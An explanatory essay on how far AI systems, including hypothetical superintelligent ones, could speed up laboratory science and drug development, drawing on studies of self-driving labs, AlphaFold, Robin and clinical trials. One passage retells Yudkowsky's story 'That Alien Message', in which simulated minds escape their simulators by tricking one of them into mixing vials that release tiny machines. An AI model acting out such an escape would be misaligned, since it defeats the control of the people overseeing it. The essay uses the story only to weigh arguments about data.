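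Self-driving laboratories use software to choose experiments and robots to carry them out. In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies that compared such software with another way of choosing experiments. The software typically reached the same result with a sixth as many experiments. Individual reductions ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold, and they tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust.

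Most of these comparisons were with random choices or a fixed grid, and a good chemist does better than either. In a simulated task with one variable, temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. In a harder task with ten variables, 50 expert chemists were ahead for the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the software was ahead on average. The software found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

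Savings of more than sixfold are possible, because these programs are statistical tools with very little knowledge of chemistry built in. But a sixfold saving in experiments doesn't mean that projects finish six times as fast. In the simulation that showed a 100-fold saving, the software needed 100 steps to match what random sampling achieved with 10,000. A big enough laboratory could run all the random samples at once, because they don't depend on one another. The software needs earlier results to choose later experiments, so it can save a great deal of material and still take more rounds.

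The aptamer project came closer to measuring reasoning. The agents in Cutts and colleagues' study designed about 1,000 candidates per round for two proteins, thrombin and myoglobin. Random strands never bound either protein, but the share of new designs that bound thrombin rose from zero in the first round to 26 percent in the second and 42 percent in the third. For myoglobin, the share fell from 10 percent to 4 percent, then rose to 34 percent.

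The agents did badly in the second myoglobin round because they had relied on a four-stranded DNA shape that sticks to almost anything. They worked this out from the data without human help and switched to other shapes. The strands did stick to myoglobin, so repeating the basic test would not have exposed the mistake without results for other proteins.

Three rounds take about a month. The traditional method starts with at least ten trillion random strands and needs 8 to 15 rounds of selection, though nobody ran the two methods side by side. The agents' entirely new designs also bound thrombin only weakly, and the strongest binders came from patterns the agents had found in earlier papers and improved.

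### Einstein and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares's boldest claim is that existing data may already contain the answer. Their main example is general relativity, which Einstein completed in November 1915. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit rotates about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Einstein's theory accounted for the difference.

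In May 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the sun during a total eclipse to test a new prediction by Einstein. He had calculated that light grazing the sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value physicists could derive from Newton's theory. The photographs supported his prediction.

The supplement argues that careful thinkers didn't need the eclipse, because Mercury's orbit had already confirmed the theory. On this view, scientists prefer new predictions mainly to avoid fitting theories to facts they already know. The argument is good in this case, because Einstein's theory had no adjustable number he could have tuned to match Mercury. But the eclipse still added evidence, because none of astronomers' other explanations for Mercury's orbit (an unseen planet, a cloud of dust or a slight change to Newton's law) implied that light would bend twice as much.

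Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the test took eight years, which is true only if one counts from 1911, when Einstein published a prediction from an unfinished version of the theory. That prediction was half the correct size. Einstein later fixed it by thinking, with no new measurement of starlight, which helps their case. However, anyone who had trusted the theory in 1911 without a test would have accepted a wrong number.

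Einstein also had more evidence to work with than Mercury's orbit. Centuries of astronomy supported Newton's law of gravity, decades of experiments supported the theory of electricity and magnetism, and precise measurements had shown that different materials fall at the same rate. His example shows how far a great thinker can get when other people have already made the right measurements.

Old data is harder to learn from in biology than in physics. Einstein's equations leave little room for adjustment, so one precise old measurement could count heavily in their favour. A human cell contains thousands of kinds of protein, and their shapes and quantities owe much to accidents of evolution. A model of a cell therefore needs many adjustable numbers, and very different models can fit the same old data. Researchers often need new measurements to find out which model is right. Some discoveries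 probably still lie unnoticed in the biological literature, though, as the use of CRISPR for gene editing once did.

### Physics from three frames of video

Yudkowsky had made a stronger claim about old data in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 and scientists like Einstein are common. One day the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit of information per second. After about six weeks people have four million bits, which seem to form a picture of a universe with different physics. Another picture arrives ten years later, and then another.

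The senders are slow-witted aliens who are simulating the human world. Humans work out the aliens' physics, gain access to their internet and trick one of them into mixing some vials that arrive by mail. The mixture produces tiny machines that let humans act in the aliens' world. Three days have passed for the aliens since they began trying to talk, and half a billion years for humans.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

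This is less absurd than it sounds. Yudkowsky acknowledges that one bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, which is also why 1,000 compounds require ten tests. But a picture can contain millions of bits, and physicists can write down the law of gravity in far fewer.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that nearly all of those bits are about the wrong things. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. A webcam would show the apples falling side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against attraction. The simplest explanation is that everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate. Once an AI has worked that out, another thousand frames of the same scene would teach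 it almost nothing.

To measure the gravitational attraction between two objects, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air. "This type of experiment cannot be conducted by accident," titotal writes. The pictures in the post were generated by programs that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

The two are partly arguing about different claims. Titotal argues that an AI could not give relativity a high probability after a few frames, whereas Yudkowsky said only that the AI would consider it. An AI that explored enough mathematics might well come across Einstein's equations, but it would need better data to know they were the right ones before it could use them. People in Yudkowsky's story also need more data to test their theories. They study the first picture for ten years and arrive at two leading theories.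 The second picture rules out one, and the third forces a major change to the other.

As titotal concedes, no real AI would be so short of data. It could read the whole scientific literature, including the laws of physics. The practical question is how much it could calculate from those laws without more experiments.

### The limits of simulation

Since the 1920s, physicists have known the equation that governs electrons in atoms, and in principle most of chemistry follows from it. But the equation is hard to solve exactly, because describing N electrons on a grid with K points in each of three dimensions requires a computer to store K^(3N) numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Even with only ten points per dimension, the computer would have to store 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

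Chemists therefore use approximations, and the more accurate ones take more computing time. The time for one popular method grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the time for a more accurate one grows with the fourth power. If the more accurate method takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it takes almost two years for 1,000 on the same computer. A superintelligent researcher might find much better approximations, and quantum computers could help with some problems, but nobody knows how much difference either would make.

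Chaos, one of the obstacles Amodei lists, sets a firmer limit. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days, and a millionfold improvement extends it by 40. Better thinking doesn't change how fast the errors grow, but it can help researchers avoid chaotic systems or predict averages instead of details.

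Simulations also need facts about the particular thing they represent. The electrical properties of a piece of silicon depend on which impurities it contains. Titotal makes a similar point about a blade of grass, whose shape depends on its density and internal structure, neither of which can be observed with a webcam. Even with a perfect simulation of human biology, a doctor could not predict how a drug would affect a patient without detailed measurements of that patient.

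### AlphaFold and the data behind it

AlphaFold shows that researchers can sometimes avoid the full calculation. It predicts a protein's structure without working out the forces on every electron. It learned from roughly 170,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that scientists have been filling since 1971, and from huge collections of protein sequences from different species. The sequences help because parts of a protein that touch tend to change together as species evolve.

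Google DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over 1,000 for every measured structure that AlphaFold learned from. Measuring a single structure can take months or years. Biologists had collected many of the sequences for other purposes, so AlphaFold used old data to answer a new question, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but a smarter AI in 1971 would not have had the archive of measured structures to learn from.

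The tools that followed can go somewhat beyond their data. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes a designed protein that binds the drug exatecan, although two major databases had no earlier structure of the drug. The designers alternated between AlphaFold 3, which predicts how a protein and a drug fit together, and a program that revised the protein's sequence.

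These methods do much worse where measurements are scarce. After their third round, Cutts and colleagues checked whether software could have picked out the myoglobin aptamers without a laboratory. They tried 12 measures from nine tools, including Boltz-2, which predicts how molecules fit together much as AlphaFold 3 does. Ten of the 12 did little or no better than chance at distinguishing strands that bound from those that did not. The other two had some success, but they only estimated how stably a strand folds and ignored the protein.

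Cutts and colleagues blame the problem on a scarcity of structural data for DNA and aptamers. Some of that gap could be closed quickly. At their price of about $3 per candidate, testing 170,000 aptamers would cost roughly half a million dollars, although knowing whether a strand binds is much less informative than knowing its structure.

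## Making laboratory experiments faster

When no calculation can replace a measurement, research goes only as fast as people and machines can measure. Experiments that take hours to weeks could be much faster, because much of the time is spent on ordering, preparing and queuing rather than the reaction itself.

### One round at the bench

Suppose a biologist wants to make an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) that can survive more heat. The biologist picks some changes to an existing enzyme, buys DNA that encodes them, and inserts the DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes the new versions. The biologist then purifies and heats them, tests which still work, and uses the results to pick the next changes. The table gives rough but typical times for one round.

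| Step | By hand | With software and robots | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the versions to make | 2 days | minutes | Software |
| Order the DNA and wait for it | 7 days | 7 days | A faster supplier |
| Insert the DNA into bacteria and check it | 5 days | 3 days | Robots, but colonies still have to grow |
| Grow the bacteria so that they make the enzyme | 2 days | 2 days | Nothing, unless the bacteria divide faster |
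| Purify the enzyme | 1 day | half a day | Robots |
| Heat it and measure its activity | 1 day | half a day | Robots |
| Analyze the data | 1 day | minutes | Software |
| Whole round | 19 days | 13 days | |

Software that did all the thinking in minutes would cut the round from 19 days to 16, making it 1.2 times as fast. Robots would save three more days. A machine in the laboratory that made the DNA in one day would save the most time, bringing the round down to a week. If software also picked more informative experiments, the project would need fewer rounds, and that speedup would multiply the speedup from shorter rounds.

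Machines have already run projects like this one. *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (2024) describes a system called SAMPLE that designed, made and tested enzymes without human direction. The best ones withstood temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the starting enzymes could. The review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* lists a project that made phytase, an enzyme that helps animals digest phosphorus, 26 times as active at nearly neutral pH. That project took four rounds of about a week each. People supplied the starting enzyme and a way to measure its activity.

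Even the time cells take to grow can sometimes be shortened by choosing a faster-growing species. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty notes that *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best. One bacterium therefore needs almost eight hours to become ten million, roughly enough for a visible colony. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt marsh bacterium, divides every 9.4 minutes and would need less than four hours. Human cells divide about once a day, so they would need more than three weeks.

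Biologists can also make protein directly from DNA without living cells, using the contents of broken-open bacteria. This takes about a day and would replace two steps in the table, inserting the DNA into bacteria and growing them. If the DNA were made on site, the whole round would take about three days, six times as fast as by hand.

Robots raise throughput much more than they cut serial time. If a person can test ten versions of the enzyme in a 19-day round and robots can test 300 in a 13-day round, the robots test 44 times as many versions per day, but each round is only 1.5 times as fast. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a laboratory that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. That averages four minutes each only because the tests ran side by side.

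A round of experiments can take only minutes when nothing has to grow or react slowly. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target color, measured the result and tried again. It did this 48 times in each of six runs. The 288 rounds took a little over 24 hours, or about five minutes each, without human intervention.

### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

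Biology experiments are usually slower than mixing dyes, even with robots. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper way to make protein without living cells. They used the contents of broken-open bacteria, which need added salts, sugars, energy sources and other ingredients. The best amounts are hard to guess because the ingredients affect one another.

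GPT-5 chose the mixtures. Robots prepared them in plates with 384 wells, kept them warm for about 20 hours, and measured how brightly a fluorescent test protein glowed. GPT-5 then analyzed the results and designed the next round. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the best published recipe's $698, and yielded 27 percent more protein per liter.

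Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, or about 3 percent of the six months, so the reaction did not limit the speed of the work. The rest of the time went to running up to 146 plates in a round, preparing ingredients and solving problems. The last three rounds took just two months, so the process was already speeding up. The robots still helped mainly by processing many plates at once. Incubating all 480 one at a time would have taken 400 days.

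People did more of the work than "autonomous" implies. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions and loaded the supplies. When identical mixtures gave very different results in the first round, they tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several that the robots could not dispense accurately. They bought ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed, and improved the bacterial extract and the DNA. The $422 figure comes from test-tube experiments that they ran by hand.

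It is hard to say how much GPT-5's reasoning contributed. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but several things had changed at once. GPT-5 had gained access to a computer, the internet and the paper describing the previous best recipe, and the staff had improved the extract and the DNA. Nobody ran the same project with human experts or simpler software choosing the mixtures. The $698 figure also came from another laboratory's paper, not from a side-by-side test.

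There is some evidence that the reasoning mattered. Before it had access to that paper, GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients that turned out to be important in the published recipe, including cheaper building blocks for RNA. Only two of its 480 plate designs had serious faults. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars.

OpenAI cautions in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the result covers one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, it made enough of six of them to see in a standard test.

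Smith and colleagues also report that such a laboratory spends most of its money on ingredients and disposable supplies, not staff. Jones argues that if thinking were free, more money would be available for experiments, but a laboratory that already spends most of its money on supplies would save little.

### What people still do

Materials science has produced some of the largest gains. MIT News describes CRESt, a system that combines robots with AI models that read the scientific literature. It explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 tests to find a better fuel-cell catalyst. According to a summary by the science publisher JoVE, the search took three months and produced a catalyst made of eight elements, with 9.3 times the performance per dollar of existing ones. The system designed new experiments using its test results and feedback from researchers.

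CRESt ran 3,500 tests in three months, or about 40 a day, which is more than a person could keep up for long. It may not have learned from each test before starting the next, so the number of tests alone does not show how many rounds it completed.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, uses robots to bake powders into new materials and examine them with X-rays. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Most of that gain probably comes from handling many samples day and night, since loading an oven with a robot does not make the powder bake faster. People still decide what to test next. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix it remotely.

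The A-Lab's team has also claimed too much. In 2023 it reported that its robots had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Outside chemists replied that the X-ray data did not support many of the claims and that the materials were not really new. *Nature*, which had published the paper, issued a correction about two years later, so agreeing on what the powders were took much longer than making them.

An AI system can catch some mistakes of this kind itself. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), a team of AI agents chose a research question, developed a theory and tested it. People had built the apparatus, which uses microwaves to control tiny magnets inside a diamond, and set safety limits. The agents spent about 30 hours rejecting 75 proposals before they accepted one. They then worked out how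 few measurements they would need to predict the diamond's response to a family of microwave pulses.

The first experiment seemed to confirm the agents' theory by meeting all ten accuracy targets they had set in advance, but two control measurements failed. The agents found that the signal had drifted during the morning and jumped when somebody switched on the room lights. They called the result inconclusive, changed the procedure and ran the experiment again for six hours. This time it passed every test. The measured signal was 40.0 units, close to the 39.7 the theory predicted, while two simpler methods predicted zero.

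Choosing the question took five times as long as the final experiment, so faster thinking would have helped this project more than the one at Ginkgo. The agents also saved time by handling the failed controls carefully, because an error that reaches a published paper can waste months of other laboratories' time.

Google has worked on making robots safer for an AI to control. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reports that the company's agents found molecules that bind tightly to proteins involved in cancer. The work is part of the same program as the aptamer project by Cutts and colleagues. According to Zhang (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, the software keeps a digital copy of the bench, including the position of the robot's arm and the amount of liquid in each well. Before sending a command, it checks for problems such as a collision or an empty container. Scientists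 still review the molecules, approve the plans and supervise the robots.

Laboratories like these are no longer rare. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* counts 50 self-driving laboratories at the University of Toronto alone.

### Co-Scientist and Robin

In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that do much of the mental work in a biology project. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticize them and compare them in pairs. Other agents improve and combine the winning hypotheses in further rounds. The system uses most of its computing time to check ideas against published work and databases.

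Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, and some showed promise in cancer cells grown in the laboratory. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that human experts guided this work and prioritized the experiments. The published result therefore shows that the system can produce ideas worth testing, but provides little evidence of how fast it could test them. Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026) reports that a newer version, announced in August, can also plan experiments and operate laboratory equipment.

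The other system, Robin, came from FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read roughly 550 papers and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. It then proposed and ranked 30 existing drugs that might do this.

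People tested the top five candidates. They gave each one to eye cells for an hour, added tiny beads for the cells to swallow, and measured the result three hours later. A compound called Y-27632 worked best. Robin suggested an experiment to see which genes the compound affected, and used the results of the first drug tests to propose more drugs. People tested ten of these, and ripasudil worked best. Doctors in Japan already prescribe it for glaucoma, another eye disease.

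Robin's main idea depended partly on a single earlier paper showing that Y-27632 helped some eye cells to swallow more. This is a small example of the kind of answer that Yudkowsky and Soares expect old data to contain, unnoticed until somebody makes the connection. Ghareeb and colleagues give others. Biologists understood the cancer drug dabrafenib well by 2010 but took another ten years to discover that it might protect hearing.

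Robin's analysis was less reliable than its ideas. It calculated that cells treated with ripasudil swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated cells, whereas a human analysis found 1.75 times as much. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Robin's conclusions. They did agree that the drug had an effect, but a fourfold disagreement over its size could easily change which drug a laboratory pursues. Showing that ripasudil helps patients would take further laboratory work and a clinical trial.

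The whole project, including building Robin and writing the paper, took two and a half months, according to Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*. Each test on cells took only about four hours, so here too the biology would have allowed a much faster project. Robin had suggested testing whether the eye cells would swallow pieces of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads instead because they were easier to get.

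Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the developers of both systems want them to work with scientists rather than replace them. Their intention for today's systems does not settle what a later system connected to better robots could do.

### The time between experiments

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues that AI mostly speeds up steps that were never the main problem. Reading papers and forming hypotheses might take only 5 percent of a project, so by Amdahl's law, doing them faster would save little time overall. Scientists also wait for grants, which take 12 to 18 months, and for ethics approvals, deliveries and shared equipment.

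Blekhman's best example is Capable, a start-up that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company saved most of the time by building its own animal facility, getting its procedures approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby.

This is good evidence that AI designs alone do not make a laboratory fast, but weaker evidence that superintelligent researchers would not make it faster. Capable removed the delays through planning and spending, and planning is mental work. An AI that could predict which supplies, approvals and equipment a project would need could arrange them in advance. It would still need the money, and the approval committees would still have to agree.

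### Reading DNA and understanding it

The Human Genome Project shows how much scientists can speed up a slow step once they concentrate on it. The project began in October 1990 and aimed to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA within 15 years, at an expected cost of $3 billion. At first, technicians poured slabs of gel by hand to separate pieces of DNA, and each reading covered several hundred letters. In 1999, with more than half of the 15 years gone, the laboratories had covered only about a tenth of the genome.

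Scientists on the Human Genome Project then moved to machines that ran 96 samples at once through thin tubes, and used robots to prepare the samples. A few large centers did most of the work. Competition from Celera, a private company trying to finish first, added to the pressure. The share of the genome they had covered rose from 10 percent to more than 90 percent in about 15 months. The project finished in April 2003, more than two years early. The US National Human Genome Research Institute puts its cost at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Scientists filled in about the last 8 percent of the sequence in 2022.

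Prices kept falling afterwards. McCarty puts the cost of reading one human genome at $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021, a drop of more than 100,000-fold.

This supports Amodei's view that people find ways around bottlenecks, but the problem was unusually well suited to a workaround. The readings did not depend on one another, so laboratories could speed up the project by buying more machines.

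Attention and demand don't always produce such gains. Writing DNA matters about as much to biologists as reading it, since they need new DNA to test most of their designs. McCarty estimates that the price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to $0.10, only a 200-fold drop, and hasn't fallen since 2020. Superintelligent researchers might find a cheaper method, but somebody would still have to build the machines and show that they make few errors.

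Genome sequencing also moved the bottleneck, because biologists can now read DNA much faster than they can find out what it does. Even in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, hundreds of genes still have no known function.

Anthropic ran into the same problem in September 2026. About 950 copies of its model Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or some 20,000 hours of work in total, and found an unusual enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. As of early October nobody knew what it did, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026). Many AI copies can share the mental work of finding a strange pattern in a database, but learning what an enzyme system does usually means putting its genes into cells, changing them and seeing what happens.

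It is also unclear how much of the discovery was Claude's. CNN reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. If people did guide the search, the 21 hours don't include all the thinking that went into it.

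### Skills that are hard to write down

Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist may know how hard to shake a tube, or notice that a dish of cells looks slightly wrong. Written instructions often leave out such details because the writer no longer thinks about them.

AI advice may not be enough to replace this experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

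That result does not rule out a modest benefit, and AI has improved since mid-2025. The trial also measured how well AI could help beginners, whereas a superintelligent researcher could direct experienced technicians or robots. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people who are given expert knowledge on a screen can quickly do skilled lab work.

Noticing something unexpected may be harder to automate than handling equipment steadily. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, whose laboratory once spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with an enzyme. Rodriques argues that a robot would need to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that should not be there. An AI could add cameras and chemical sensors, but it would have to know what to look for, or collect enough data to spot a problem that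 nobody had predicted. The agents in Mansouri and colleagues' study spotted such a problem with the room lights, but they had a continuous record of the signal, and the fault showed up clearly in it.

Most self-driving laboratories avoid much of the difficulty by repeating a few procedures that engineers have prepared for them, so a new experiment can require a lot of new engineering. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system that can do much of this engineering itself. It makes a digital model of the equipment, practices in simulation, and then tries the movements on real robots. When its cameras were not accurate enough for a delicate insertion, it used the forces on the robot's arm to guide the movement.

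The system used these skills to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light hits them, in 96 wells. The experiment had 19 robotic stages and included eight hours at 60 °C. Researchers set the goal and approved the plans. The robots' skills reduced the work needed to start the experiment but didn't shorten the eight hours at 60 °C.

Skills may also be easier to transfer between robots than between people. A technician can take months to train another, whereas a laboratory can save a robot's movements as software and copy them to any number of robots. The copied movements may still fail on a different arm or with a slightly different tube. Bai and colleagues list sharing skills between laboratories as future work, along with testing whether reusing them saves engineering time.

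## Experiments that take months or years

Robots can take days off a laboratory test, but showing that a new drug works in people still takes years. Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that it takes ten years and billions of dollars to design one drug, and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. But most of those ten years are spent testing the drug.

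### The stages of drug development

A company first studies a new drug in the laboratory and in animals. In Phase 1 trials, it looks for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen people. In Phase 2, it gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In Phase 3, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in more than a thousand patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

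Most of the figures in the table come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), which used data from 2000 to 2018. Stages overlap, so each time runs from the start of one stage to the start of the next. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives a usual range of three to five years for finding a compound, and the table uses the midpoint, 48 months.

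| Stage | Months | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a compound | 48 | |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 17 | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 27 | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 26 | 66% |
| FDA review | 16 | 88% |
| Whole process | 165 | 8.5% |

Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate because it is usually the first real test of whether the idea behind the drug is right. The odds also depend on the disease. About 16 percent of drugs for infections that enter laboratory and animal tests reach the market, compared with 4 percent of cancer drugs.

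Trials have not become faster since then. In the table, getting from the start of Phase 1 to approval takes about seven years. *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), by the health-data company IQVIA, puts the median for clinical development at ten years in 2025, though IQVIA measures the time differently.

### If discovery took no time

If a superintelligent researcher could find the right compound instantly, the process in the table would take 117 months instead of 165, making it only 1.4 times as fast. If computer models also replaced all the laboratory and animal tests, it would take 86 months, making it 1.9 times as fast. With IQVIA's figure of ten years for the clinical stages, the two speedups would be 1.3 and 1.7 times.

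A better researcher should also pick compounds that fail less often. If every failure rate in the table halved, the share of candidates reaching the market would rise from 8.5 percent to 36 percent. At the costs that Sertkaya and colleagues report, spending up to approval would fall from about $450 million per approved drug to $210 million, so the same budget would produce about 2.2 times as many drugs. That increase is smaller than the rise in the success rate because more candidates would reach Phase 3, the most expensive stage. Each drug would still take as long as before.

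Lower failure rates save much more time when researchers have to learn from one failure before making the next attempt. At the failure rates in the table, a company that tested one candidate at a time would wait 58 years on average for its first approval. If the failure rates halved, it would wait 19 years. Real companies test many candidates at once, but that helps less with a poorly understood disease such as Alzheimer's, because candidates based on the same mistaken theory will all fail.

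Nobody knows whether AI can halve the failure rates. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a program that, given one drug that won approval and one that did not, ranks the approved drug higher about 80 percent of the time. However, its most useful inputs included the results of earlier trials and the company's track record, so its predictions were not based on biology alone.

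### AI-designed drugs in 2026

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The table shows three of the most advanced candidates and one that failed.

| Drug | Disease | Stage | Results | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA review | Completely clear skin in 36.5% of patients, against 13.9% on a rival drug | Decision due in March 2027 |
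| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) | Phase 3 | In Phase 2a, lung capacity rose 98 ml on the highest dose and fell 20 ml on placebo | Results due in October 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Phase 3 | None yet from Phase 3 | Results due in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Stopped | Did not get past an early trial | None |

Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, describes the trial that produced the zasocitinib results. Calling zasocitinib an AI drug overstates AI's role. Its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, combined physics simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against an already known target. The company's head of research told a reporter that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so the drug will have taken about seven years to reach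 a decision. The disease made this easier, because doctors can see within 16 weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared.

Rentosertib is a better test of AI, because AI suggested both the protein to target and the molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the drug's developers went from target to candidate in about 18 months. That saved them 1.5 to 3.5 years. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company behind the drug, announced in September that it had treated the first Phase 3 patient. That trial alone should take about three years to produce results.

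AI seems to help at the start of human testing. IQVIA (2026) found that 75 percent of AI-enabled programs at small companies passed Phase 1 in the most recent three-year period, compared with 60 percent of all drugs in Sertkaya and colleagues' older data. If later pass rates stayed the same, a drug's chance of getting from Phase 1 to approval would rise from 12.5 to 15.6 percent. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the advantage may not last in later trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and a safe molecule aimed at the wrong protein will still fail in Phase 2.

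### Where the years go

Biology accounts for only about a third of the expected length of Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for a year, but the trial should last about 37 months. Most of the other two years will probably be spent recruiting 320 patients at 47 hospitals in China. If recruitment takes two years, each hospital will enroll, on average, one patient every three and a half months.

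Doubling the number of hospitals that recruit patients could save a year, if the new hospitals recruited as fast as the others. AI could also search medical records for suitable patients. But the disease is rare, and other trials need the same patients. *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models* also names recruitment as a reason trials last so long, and cites a rise in the median length of Phase 3 trials from 33 months in 2008 to 39 in 2015.

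An instant FDA review would take only a tenth off the 165 months. The agency can also review some drugs faster, and averages 9.6 months for cancer drugs. It accepted zasocitinib for priority review in September 2026 and should decide in mid-March, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Regulators affect the timeline more by deciding how much evidence a company needs. If they required less, patients would end up taking some of the drugs that now fail in Phase 3, which are a third of those that enter it.

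Companies also lose time between trials while they study results, plan and raise money. The IQVIA Institute reports that these gaps have grown by three months. Delay also costs money. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate the average cost of a new drug at $173 million, or $516 million including failures. The total rises to $879 million when they add the return that investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime. Faster trials would therefore be cheaper, leaving money for more of them.

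### Larger effects need fewer patients

A drug that works very well needs a much smaller trial. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, at the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, researchers need roughly

n = 16 (σ/δ)²

patients in each group. Here δ is the average difference the drug makes, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary anyway. If the drug's effect is a quarter of a standard deviation, each group needs 256 patients. If the effect is twice as large, 64 are enough, and if it is four times as large, 16 are.

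AZT, the first AIDS drug, had such an effect. In a trial that began in 1986, 19 of 137 patients on placebo died, compared with one of 145 on AZT. The researchers stopped the trial after about seven months so that everyone could have the drug. The FDA approved it in March 1987, about two years after laboratory tests first showed that it worked against the virus. But later trials found that the benefit of AZT alone faded as the virus became resistant, which a seven-month trial could not have shown.

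Small trials can also mislead. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a Phase 2a trial of rentosertib that divided 71 patients into four groups. With about 18 patients per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of nearly one standard deviation or more. A weaker drug might have produced the same impressive result by luck.

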